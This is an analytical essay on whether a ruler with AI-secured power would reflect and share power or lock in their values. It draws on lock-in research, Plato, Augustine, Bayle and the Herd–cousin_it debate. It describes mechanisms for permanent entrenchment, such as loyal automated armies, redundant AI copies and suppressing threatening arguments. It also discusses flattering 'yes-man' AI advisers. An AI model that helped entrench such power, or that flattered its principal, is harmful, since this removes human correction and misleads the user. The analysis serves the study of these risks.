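# Whether reflection would lead a ruler to lock in their own values instead of sharing power

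## What a ruler would lock in, and how AI could make it permanent

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day give one person or a small group secure power over a country or the whole world, meaning control that no rival, subject or successor can realistically take away. Suppose a ruler with such power reflects on what they should value, alone or with other people, consults AI advisers about facts, plans and ethics, and concludes that their values are right. They then have to decide what to do with their power. They could share it, which here means giving others a say over the future that the ruler cannot take back at will. Or they could entrench it, taking steps to make their power, their values or both hard to change.

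Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examine a hopeful view in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). On this view, even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it and mostly bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, but report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed it. A ruler might instead become sure of their values and permanently prevent anyone from reconsidering them. How worrying this is depends on whether a ruler can do that, which no ruler has yet managed.

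### What lock-in means

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), define lock-in in terms of probability. An important feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards. They mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition.

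They define global value lock-in by applying the same test to values. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others. To count as lock-in, this has to last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the future is.

A locked-in society can still change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The winner's system of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country won could still determine much of how the long-run future goes.

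The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that definitions of this kind leave out a dictator who keeps shaping society the same way and could change course at any time, but won't. The probabilistic definition counts this as lock-in. However, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that it also puts a rash decision to impose one person's best guess in the same category as a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen to a new argument. Which of those two descriptions fits a ruler who has reflected matters a great deal.

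### How an AI-enforced constitution could last

Past rulers left laws and scriptures that other people had to interpret and enforce. MacAskill, building on work by Finnveden and his co-authors, describes how a ruler could do without those people. He assumes that a single dominant power wants a constitution, however complicated, to hold indefinitely. He also assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

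The ruler first has engineers build an AI system that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue the goal its makers intend. But the ruler needs to solve only a fairly easy version of it, because human-level systems would be enough and there is no need to align a superintelligence. A dominant power can also forbid rival systems, so its own can be slow and expensive, and engineers can spend years inspecting each one before it is used.

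Next the ruler gives the system the means to enforce the constitution. The system might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, defer to the system in disputes and watch for anyone building machines that disobey the constitution. This removes a check that every dictator has faced so far. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. A completely loyal automated army would not desert.

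The ruler then stores copies of the system in many places. Hardware corrupts data, but if random damage strikes each copy independently, the chance that it alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The ruler can correct computing errors in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that a computation of *w* operations then needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is enormous. The copies have to be far apart, because a meteor that hits a data centre damages everything in it at once. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

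The last step, checking later systems against the original, is harder than storing it. A system that enforces rules in a changing world has to keep learning, and what it learns may shift its goals. So the ruler keeps the first version and reloads it whenever there is doubt. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a possible check in which the institution starts several fresh copies, gives each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and lets them discuss the case. If some argument reliably leads well-informed copies to conclusions that fresh copies reject, a cautious institution could build simple systems to recognise that argument and steer everyone away from it. It could also halt progress in philosophy altogether. The ruler's values could then survive even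 if reflection would show them to be incoherent, because nobody would examine them.

These claims concern what someone could build. Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and defence against outsiders solid. They are less certain of the arguments about alignment and drifting goals, though they know of no credible objection to total stability. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since one willing to stagnate could avoid most sources of change. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens. A ruler would not need to secure all that time at the start, because each secure period could give them time to arrange a longer one, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

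### Long life and designed successors

Death has been the other limit on rulers. It usually leaves the regime in place, but it can change what the regime does. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still intact through the following year. Communist parties kept power in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died, but their conduct changed. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), observed that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people go back to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

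Rulers who did not age would end that kind of change, and some current rulers are interested in extending their lives. According to Jacob Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 in 1950 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping telling Vladimir Putin that people could soon live to 150, and Putin talking of repeated organ transplants as a route to immortality. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) cautioned that ageing affects the whole body, so liver transplants are unlikely to help. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) described a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates, part of a search for ways to slow ageing. A close friend of Putin heads the institute that helped create the bank.

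Longer life alone might do little to keep a ruler in power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the end of ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Most dictators lose power to people around them well before they would die of old age. But a loyal automated army would protect a dictator from those people, and ageing would then matter much more than it does in Sandberg's historical data.

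A ruler might be able to stay in power without a living body. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. A ruler content to die could instead design their successors. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may become able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill expects that the subjects of such a dictatorship would sincerely support it, because they would have that preference from the start, and that the regime would not need to spy on them. A ruler might also alter their own mind so that a favoured belief could never change.

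### Keeping power and fixing values

A ruler with these tools has to decide whether to keep power and whether to fix the values that the power will serve. The Soviet and Chinese examples illustrate that these are separate decisions, and a ruler could do either without the other.

Mary I and Elizabeth I of England each tried both to keep power and to make their own religious values permanent. Mary burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Her religious settlement ended soon after her death, when Elizabeth outlawed the Mass. Elizabeth also executed scores of Catholics.

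After Mao, the Chinese Communist Party kept power while its values changed, although it is a party and not a single ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more deliberate way this could happen, in which a group first makes its society very stable and puts off deciding what to lock in. Its members reflect for hundreds of years and gradually become more confident and less likely to change their minds, so their values end up fixed, perhaps without anyone ever deciding to fix them.

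Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, is the best illustration of a ruler who gives up power, which he did twice. Plutarch warns in *Life of Lycurgus* that everything about the man is disputed, so the story can illustrate a possibility but is poor evidence of anything. When his brother the king died, Lycurgus took the throne and held it for eight months, until his brother's widow gave birth to a son. He laid the baby on the royal seat and declared him king. He governed for a while as guardian, then went abroad to escape rumours that he wanted the crown. This first time he gave up power, he did not lock anything in.

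Lycurgus returned to Sparta and remade the state, with thirty armed men in the marketplace to frighten his opponents. He created a council of elders whose vote equaled the kings' on the most important matters, and he redistributed the land. According to Plutarch, once the laws were working well, he wanted to make them permanent. He told the Spartans he needed to consult the oracle at Delphi on one more matter, and he had the kings, elders and citizens swear to change nothing until he returned. The oracle pronounced the laws good. Lycurgus sent that answer home and starved himself to death so that the oath would never expire. In one version of the story, his friends scattered his ashes at sea at his request, in case the Spartans brought his remains home and claimed that the oath had ended.

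Plutarch claims that the laws then stood for five hundred years and that none of the next fourteen kings changed them, but his own account contradicts this. He describes two kings adding a clause that let them and the elders dismiss the assembly if it distorted a motion, and he dates the ephors, officials who curbed the kings, to about 130 years after Lycurgus. Lycurgus had also kept foreigners out because he thought strange doctrines lead to new decisions, but gold and silver came in after a war and, in Plutarch's view, brought the laws down. The Spartan oath held only as long as people kept their word and Lycurgus stayed away. An AI-enforced constitution would be much harder to get around, because a stored copy of the lawgiver could keep answering questions and enforcing the answers.

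Lycurgus held no office at the end, and Spartan citizens voted on the motions put before them, but he left them no say over the laws themselves. A ruler who binds an army of machines to their values and then retires has done the same thing. Even giving up real power can help a ruler entrench what remains. When King Theopompus accepted the ephors, his wife reproached him for leaving his sons less royal power than he had inherited. He replied that it would be greater, because it would last longer.

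The younger Lycurgus's choice to give up power and leave values open also has a modern counterpart. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that people who are very unsure what the future should look like might leave the decision to later generations, and build institutions that only democratic voting or moral reflection can change. Such people would still be fixing the conditions under which others decide.

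### Open-ended and constrained reflection

Which of these courses a ruler takes will depend partly on how they reflect. Reflection can be open-ended, so that it may overturn any of the values the thinker began with, or constrained, so that it treats some of them as fixed. An example from *Convergence and Compromise* can illustrate the difference. Suppose you have some money to spend on a birthday present for your partner. Your reflection is constrained if you take it for granted that your partner comes first and think only about what they would like. It becomes open-ended if you also ask whether your partner's interests deserve more weight than a stranger's, and are prepared to find that they don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is fundamentally mistaken. A ruler could ask an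 AI adviser either question.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a woman, Alice, who wants to help the poor and could have either of two motives. She may care only about the poor, in which case she would carry on even if she learned that something else did more good. Philosophers call this being motivated to do good "de re", roughly "of the thing itself". Or she may help the poor because she believes that this is best, and would switch if she learned otherwise. She is then motivated to do good "de dicto", meaning that she wants to do whatever is best. A ruler with this second motive has a reason to reflect without limits, since any of their starting values might be wrong. That reason weakens as the ruler becomes more certain, and a ruler who feels sure they have found what is best may see no benefit in keeping the question open.

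## The case that a ruler who is right should keep control for good

A ruler who feels sure of their values might go further and conclude that they have a duty to keep control. The strongest version of this argument doesn't rely on greed or vanity. It needs only a ruler who wants the future to go well:

1. The ruler's present values are correct.
2. If other people gain a lasting say, they will sooner or later replace those values with worse ones.
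3. The loss would be vast, because it would affect everyone who lives afterwards, and lasting, because whoever takes over could make the worse values permanent.
4. Permanent control would prevent this.
5. So a ruler who lets go of control is being reckless with everyone's future.

The third premise gives a ruler a stronger reason to keep power than politicians have had before. A party that loses an election can try to win the next one, but a ruler who gives up power may never regain it, because a successor could use an AI-enforced constitution to keep power just as effectively.

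MacAskill summarizes this reasoning in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Whatever you value, having power in the future helps you protect it, and you have to fight to keep that power because other people want it too. He asks why someone who has entrenched their power for a short time wouldn't do so for a little longer. Failing to lock in your values "might seem morally reckless". A liberal would not want to risk a fascist regime taking over one day, and a fascist would not want to risk their regime falling to communism or liberal democracy.

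MacAskill gives this argument as a reason to expect that people who gain power will try to keep it, and he considers that dangerous. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, which a dictator would never have to do. He also thinks that the people likely to become global dictators are more often sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic than the average person, and so more likely to do terrible things, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. These are good reasons for everyone else to worry, but they are unlikely to persuade a ruler who accepts the argument, since that ruler will not see themselves as that sort of person.

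### Plato's pilot and Augustine's patient

Plato gave the classic defence of the first premise in *The Republic*. His main speaker, Socrates, says that cities will never be free of their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers, because philosophers have knowledge and everyone else has only opinion. Most people see many beautiful things and many just acts, each of which can look ugly or unjust from some angle, while philosophers grasp beauty and justice themselves, which never change. Socrates and his companion agree that knowledge is infallible and that opinion can be wrong. Socrates compares people without this knowledge to the blind, and says that a guardian must be able to see.

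A story about a ship, also in *The Republic*, supports the second premise. The captain is tall and strong, but a little deaf and short-sighted, and he knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the captain, seize the ship and feast on its stores. They dismiss the true pilot, who has studied the seasons, stars and winds, as a useless star-gazer. The voyage will go badly if the crew keeps steering.

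Plato's philosophers would take thorough control. They would wipe the city and its customs clean, like a tablet, before writing any laws. Afterwards the city would always need some living authority who understood the constitution as its founder did. MacAskill imagines an AI system in this role. Socrates says that one philosopher would be enough to start all this if a city obeyed him.

But Plato did not believe the fourth premise. According to *The Republic*, even the ideal constitution will eventually dissolve, because everything that has a beginning has an end. Plato also has Socrates argue that the best-governed state is the one whose rulers are most reluctant to govern. Socrates concedes that most people who devote themselves to philosophy turn out to be rogues, and that gifted people do the greatest harm when their education goes wrong. If so, many people who thought they were the true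 pilot would be mistaken.

The comparison with a pilot has another problem. Everyone on board can see whether a good pilot has brought the ship to port. But people who disagree about values disagree about which goal a ruler should pursue, and achieving a goal would not settle whether it was the right one.

Augustine, in *Letter 93*, thought he did have results to cite. He was a Catholic bishop in North Africa, writing in 408 to Vincentius, who led a small offshoot of the Donatists, Christians who had broken with the Catholic Church. Roman emperors were using fines and exile to push the Donatists back into the Church. Augustine explains that he had opposed this at first, believing Catholics should "act only by words, fight only by arguments", because coercion would fill the Church with people who were only pretending to be Catholics.

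Augustine's colleagues changed his mind with examples. His own town had once been entirely Donatist, but fear of the emperors' edicts had brought it into the Church, and its people now detested the sect they had left. Some converts told him they had already known the truth but could not break with custom. Others said they had believed false rumours about the Church, or had never bothered to look into the question until they stood to lose something.

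Augustine compared the sect's violent members to a man delirious with fever who is running headlong to his death. A friend who ties him down will seem like an enemy at the time, but the man will be grateful once he recovers, and leaving him free would be cruel. Augustine compared members who stayed only out of habit to patients sinking into a fatal sleep, whom someone had to shake awake. He thought that frightening people without also teaching them would be a kind of tyranny, but he otherwise judged coercion by what it pushed people towards and by who was "on the side of truth". His example was that Pharaoh and Moses both treated the Israelites harshly, but Pharaoh did so from lust for power and Moses from love.

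Augustine's example is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that reflection makes people gentler, because he listened to his colleagues, changed his mind in response to evidence, and became more willing to use force. But the evidence was weaker than he thought. When the law punishes members of one church, people who have moved to the other have good reason to sound grateful, which was close to Augustine's original worry. He was also reflecting only on methods. The converts in his town could not show him that the Catholics were right, since a Donatist emperor could presumably have produced grateful converts too. If a future ruler designed their own subjects, the subjects' gratitude would be no evidence at all, because the ruler could have made every one of them grateful.

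### How sure a ruler would need to be

Augustine seems to have had little doubt that his side was right. A ruler who has doubts can still use the argument, and simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers can indicate how much doubt the ruler can have before the argument fails.

Suppose the future is worth 1 if the right values end up governing it and 0 otherwise. The ruler can lock in their present values, share power permanently, or keep power and think longer before deciding. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler's present values are right, *s* the chance that a shared process ends up with the right values, and *k* the chance that the ruler would have the right values after keeping power and thinking longer. These probabilities are the expected values of the three choices, so locking in is better than sharing when *p* is greater than *s*, and better than waiting when *p* is greater than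 *k*.

Whether a ruler should lock in their values depends as much on their opinion of everyone else as on their confidence in themselves. A ruler with *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.4 does better by locking in than by sharing, despite thinking there is a 40% chance that the values they are making permanent are wrong. A ruler with *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.995 is almost certain of being right but should still share, because sharing cuts the chance of losing everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

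It helps to split *s* into two parts. Let *a* be the chance that a shared process would keep the ruler's values if they are right, and *b* the chance that it would find the right values if the ruler is wrong. Then

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

and locking in beats sharing when

*p*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*b*.

The left side is the chance that the ruler is right and other people would throw the right values away. The right side is the chance that the ruler is wrong and other people would correct the mistake. The first ruler's figures fit *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, and the second ruler's fit *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. The second ruler is sure that other people would not throw the right values away, so sharing power carries no risk of losing them and might correct a mistake.

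This makes the argument depend heavily on the second premise, which is hard to reconcile with the first. If a ruler reached their values by good reasoning, other people should be able to follow the same reasoning, and *a* should be high. The ruler needs to explain why others would fail where they succeeded. Augustine attributed such failure to custom and fear.

A ruler might instead believe that people who reflect well still end up with different values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that there would be a case for seeking personal power if beings with different preferences almost never converged on the same values. They recommend acting mostly on the assumption that convergence would be broad, partly because an ordinary person could achieve so little if it weren't. Someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold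 still has only a ten-millionth. This reason doesn't apply to a ruler who already has all the power.

The ruler might also deny that there are any moral facts to converge on. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another exactly when you prefer it. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, society is then very unlikely to converge on what you now prefer, because other people prefer other things. A ruler who held this view could put *p* near 1 and *s* near 0, which would make the decision easy. But "correct" would then mean only that the ruler prefers these values, so the ruler could no longer claim to be saving anyone else from a mistake.

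If longer thought tends to correct errors, *k* will be higher than *p*. With *k* = 0.7, the ruler who had *p* = 0.6 should put off locking in their values and keep thinking. They would prefer to lock in at once only if they expected further thought to make them less likely to be right. But their doubts give them a reason to leave their values open while keeping all of their power, and they may get the same answer each time they redo the sum. The ruler also supplies all three numbers, and powerful people may overrate their own judgement.

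### Moral trade and threats

In practice, people with different values can often all get most of what they want, whereas the case so far has assumed that the right values either win completely or lose completely. Philosophers call exchanges that people make for moral reasons, often because they disagree about what matters most, "moral trade". In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both think the world is better for it.

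They also describe a much larger trade. Suppose most people want a future that common sense would recognise as wonderful, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get a future almost as good as possible by its own standards. Groups might also produce what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

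Suppose a compromise of this kind secures 0.9 of what matters on every serious view. Locking in is still worth *p*, so it is better only when *p* is greater than 0.9. The ruler with *p* = 0.6 should now compromise, even though they think they are more likely to be right than anyone else.

The threshold changes if locking in the wrong values is worth something other than zero. If the wrong values would still secure half of what matters, locking in is worth *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is better than sharing power once the ruler is more than 80% sure of being right. If the wrong values would make the future as bad as the right ones would make it good, the ruler has to be more than 95% sure.

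But 0.9 may be far too optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that trade would achieve much between people who value every additional galaxy as much as the last and care about the distant future as much as the present. In their example, two people who both value worship but worship different gods probably have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because no single activity can serve both gods.

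A ruler in that position gains nothing by dividing the galaxies. Suppose they give their own view a probability of 0.6 and a single rival view 0.4, and the value achieved under each view is proportional to its share of the galaxies. An equal split has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.6 for keeping everything. Any split that gives the rival view a share has an expected value below 0.6.

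Bargaining can also go badly wrong because people can make threats as well as offers. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. On many moral views, bad things matter more than good things, so carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources.

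If there is a 1 in 10 chance that threats make the shared future as bad as the best future would be good, the compromise is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71. A ruler who is 75% sure of their values would then lock them in. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is not obvious that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. A defender of permanent control can add that under a single secure ruler, nobody else could threaten anyone. This is probably the defender's best answer to the case for compromise, although it assumes the ruler would not do terrible things unprovoked.

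A secure ruler also has little need to trade. What people get from a bargain depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, and this ruler would then get their way. Only their own doubts, or concern for what other people want, would lead them to bargain. They might then hand out galaxies but keep the ability to take them back. That would be generous, but to share power they would have to bind themselves not to take the galaxies back. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts possible, so a ruler who wanted to bind themselves probably could.

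### Bayle's objection

Nearly thirteen centuries after Augustine wrote his letter, French Catholics used his example to justify forced conversions. Louis XIV's government had lodged soldiers in Protestant homes, where they looted, raped and beat their hosts, and in 1685 the king revoked the edict that had given Protestants some freedom. Defenders of this policy cited the treatment of the Donatists. They also cited a verse Augustine had used, from a parable in which a man tells his servant to find guests for a feast and "compel them to come in".

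Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher living in Rotterdam, published a reply in 1686. According to Kilcullen and Kukathas's *Bayle & Religious Conflict*, the French authorities had been unable to catch Bayle after an earlier book and had instead jailed his brother, who died in his cell. Bayle had also been sure of his beliefs and then changed his mind, converting to Catholicism at 21 and returning to Protestantism the following year.

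Solère (2016), in *The Coherence of Bayle's Theory of Toleration*, sets out Bayle's main argument. Suppose God ordered the true Church to convert people by force in order to protect it and help it grow. Every sect believes it is the true Church, so each would persecute all the others, including the true one. The order might then destroy the Church God wanted to protect.

The same objection applies to a rule that anyone with the correct values should make them permanent. Liberals, fascists and communists would all follow it, each sure that their own values were correct. While they are still competing for power, the rule gives each of them a reason to seize it before the others do. This part of the objection no longer applies once one ruler is secure, because no rival can then act on the rule. But the ruler still has to work out whether their own values are correct.

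Defenders of persecution replied that only those who are in fact right may use force. John Calvin had made this argument a century earlier, after Geneva burned Michael Servetus for his views on the Trinity. Sébastien Castellion asked how people could justify killing one another over doctrines that nobody had settled. According to Kilcullen and Kukathas, Calvin answered that Castellion's argument implied that nothing could be known and cast doubt even on belief in God. He added that Catholics still had no right to persecute Protestants, because the Protestants were right.

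Bayle, in *Philosophical Commentary on the Words of the Gospel*, responds that people can act only on what they take to be true. People with a mistaken conscience will therefore feel entitled to do for their beliefs whatever people with a correct conscience may do for the truth. If God commanded everyone to establish the truth by fire and sword, a Socinian, who denied the Trinity, would have to fight for Socinianism just as a Calvinist would have to fight for Calvinism, because each would believe their own doctrine was the truth.

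Bayle went further and argued that they would be right to obey, since defying your conscience is the worst thing you can do. He imagined two people who each meet an honest beggar and mistake him for a cheat whom it would be wrong to help. One gives him money anyway, on a whim, and the other sends him away with harsh words. Bayle thought the first had acted worse, because he did what he believed was wrong. Many readers will disagree with him about that, but his objection to Calvin's reply requires only that a mistaken ruler who tries to follow the rule will do exactly what a correct one would.

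To apply Calvin's reply, a ruler needs something they can check beforehand. The reply might still be true in hindsight, because an observer who knew the right values could look back and pick out the ruler who had been justified. Imagine ten possible rulers who all think hard, become certain, and end up with ten incompatible sets of values. At most one of them is right, but all ten believe they are. If all ten had the chance to act on the reply, at least nine would lock in the wrong values. A ruler who knows nothing that sets them apart from the other nine should put *p* at no more than about 0.1, however certain they feel.

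Calvin had a point, because disagreement alone can't show that nobody knows anything. A doctor who disagrees with a delirious patient has no reason to lose confidence, but the doctor can point to other patients who recovered. A ruler would need comparable evidence that they could check and that a mistaken ruler wouldn't also have. Sincerity and years of reflection aren't enough, since all ten rulers have those. Agreement would be better evidence, but only if the ruler leaves people free to object, as John Stuart Mill later argued against those who assume they are infallible.

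Bayle suggested a test earlier in the same book. Passion can persuade people that something profitable is also reasonable, and custom can make a bad practice look decent. So he advised people to set aside their private interests and the customs of their country, imagine that the practice was new and that they were free to accept or reject it, and ask whether they would still think it just. A ruler could ask this about permanent rule by someone who feels certain, and the answer might deter some rulers. But each ruler would be running the test alone, and nobody has a larger private interest in the result.

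Bayle's critics have long pointed out that his theory seems to excuse a persecutor who sincerely believes in persecution. Solère argues that it doesn't, because for Bayle an act is good only if it follows conscience and is also good in itself, so the sincere persecutor still does wrong. Kilcullen and Kukathas describe Bayle's more practical answer, which is that other people should try to correct the persecutor's error and meanwhile make sure he never has the power to act on it, but it is too late to keep power from a ruler who already holds it securely.

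## The case that a secure ruler would keep learning

If nobody can take power away from a ruler with mistaken values, those values will be corrected only if the ruler changes their mind. Seth Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that this would probably happen. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Herd, who did research in computational cognitive neuroscience until the end of 2022, accepts that power and bad behaviour have gone together throughout history. But he blames the struggle for power, and thinks that holding power in complete safety would make most people better.

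### Why past rulers may be a poor guide

Herd blames much of the harm that past rulers did on competition, fear and bad information. People have nearly always had to compete harder to gain more power, and hard competition brings out the worst in them. Most monarchs also knew that if they lost the throne, their enemies might torture and kill them and their families. Their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them and hide bad news.

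Herd gives the example of a regional Soviet party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The region slaughtered so many animals that it crippled production for years, and the official later killed himself. Herd thinks famines caused by mismanagement killed about ten times as many people under dictators as malice did, although he says the figure depends on how you count deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted.

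Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression teaches people to hide their discontent, so a dictator can't tell how much there is and may end up less secure. He called this the "dictator's dilemma." *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which enough repression leaves both the ruler and the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is. This supports Herd's claim that dictators are badly informed, but a ruler who learned who hated them would not necessarily treat those people any better.

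A secure ruler with a truthful superintelligence would have no rivals, nothing to fear and excellent information. They would also have no need to exploit anyone. Herd points out that Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence could make every subject richer than a king at almost no cost. (He says that everything he knows about serfdom in this period came from asking AI models, so the example illustrates his point more than it supports it.)

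Herd expects a secure ruler to keep learning. Critics would call the ruler a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and the ruler would almost certainly ask their superintelligent AI whether the critics had a point. Herd thinks the AI would flatter the ruler only if told to, and the ruler would remember giving that instruction, whereas people usually don't notice ordinary self-deception. He also thinks people with secure power would be unlikely to commit to one set of values, because that would mean giving up freedom, and that few people could hold a grudge for centuries. He therefore expects the long-run future to depend less on the ruler's initial values than on decades or centuries of safe reflection. He thinks most people would end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

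Herd says that secure power "probably purifies" people, meaning that their beliefs and values become more coherent. He acknowledges that this would be very bad if a ruler's values were cruel on balance. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% if one powerful person controls a superintelligence for as long as they like. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%. These are personal judgements, not derived from data. Herd says that he could find no better evidence in either direction and that nobody should bet the future on these estimates.

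He would prefer to slow or pause AI development, and he doesn't recommend dictatorship as an ideal. But he argues that if people do build superintelligence that obeys orders, it would be safer for very few people to control it than for many, because any one of the many might use it to make weapons that nobody could defend against.

The good outcomes Herd describes don't require the ruler to share power. He imagines a ruler who lets people think and speak freely, so that society's moral progress gradually reaches the ruler, mostly through the AI adviser. The ruler could still stop listening at any time. Herd's point that people avoid binding themselves also counts against sharing power, since giving others a permanent say gives up freedom as surely as fixing one's own beliefs does. If he is right, the most likely result is a ruler who keeps all their power and never fully decides how to use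 it.

### The debate with cousin_it

Herd developed his argument in a written debate with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, who thinks that rule by one or a few people would probably go terribly. They exchanged first drafts in private, and each then revised his own to stand up better against the other's. After about ten rounds over roughly a month, they agreed to stop and publish, though neither had persuaded the other. Herd later wrote that they had mostly been making separate points, because cousin_it was warning against putting an elite in charge while Herd was warning against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. Both would rather that nobody built superintelligence, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders.

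Cousin_it's main example is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and also ruled the Congo. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. Since the same man ruled both, cousin_it concludes that he treated them differently because he had different amounts of power over them. Herd attributes the difference to the rubber trade. Leopold had more power over the Congolese and also more to gain from abusing them, so this case alone can't show which explanation is right.

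Cousin_it argues that people would not be safe just because a ruler with superintelligence did not need their labour. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and that did not protect them. Herd answers that Americans wanted Native Americans' land, and a ruler with whole galaxies to use would not need to take anyone's. Cousin_it also worries that a ruler with plenty to spare might prefer to use it for new creatures of their own design.

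His argument is stronger for rulers who want to do good. A ruler with a religion or an ideology might force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to create something like the New Soviet Man, the ideal citizen that Soviet leaders hoped to produce. Superintelligence would not remove this motive, because the ruler wants people themselves to be different. Augustine's argument for coercing the Donatists had nothing to do with profit, and it would have convinced him just as much if he had been immensely rich and perfectly safe.

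Cousin_it doubts that such a ruler would accept a truthful adviser who might change their mind. He says that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not let its AI restrict what the government does. A ruler with a yes-man AI could drift into a private world where other people seemed less and less real. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the character of AI advisers as a choice for developers, who could build advisers that confirm what users already think or ones that push users to question it. Herd has to assume that someone builds the second kind and that the ruler keeps using it.

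Herd concedes part of this in a footnote, where he accepts that there are reasons to expect "loose lock-in in the short term". He says leaders attract flatterers, and an objective superintelligence would only partly make up for them. People also tend to double down on bad decisions and avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and he says this will lead rulers to tell their AI explicitly to flatter them. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that a ruler would be unlikely to ask for flattery. His case then depends on the ruler changing the instruction later, after years of hearing that they are right.

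### What abundance would and would not change

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post by another author, offers a similar but simpler hope. Most people care at least slightly about strangers. If superintelligence made it possible to give everyone a wonderful life with very little sacrifice, only a few of the people in charge would have to act on that concern. One reader replied that many people also have an urge to dominate others, often much stronger than their altruism. Abundance would make that urge easy to indulge too.

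A commenter on Herd's post called his argument wishful thinking. The commenter argued that good people refrain from hurting others even when they would gain by it, so showing that past rulers hurt people for profit or pleasure does not show that they were decent underneath. Herd replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer be a motive. Their views are closer than they sound, because Herd himself describes the Russian nobles as giving others' wellbeing a little weight, and the commenter would presumably agree that it was very little.

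A ruler who gives other people's interests a little weight might provide everyone with a comfortable life, but is much less likely to give them a say. Growing richer makes it easier for a ruler to give away goods, but it doesn't make it easier to share power, because the ruler can no longer decide alone on anything that others gain the right to decide. So even if Herd is right about how a rich and secure ruler would treat their subjects, the ruler might still never share power.

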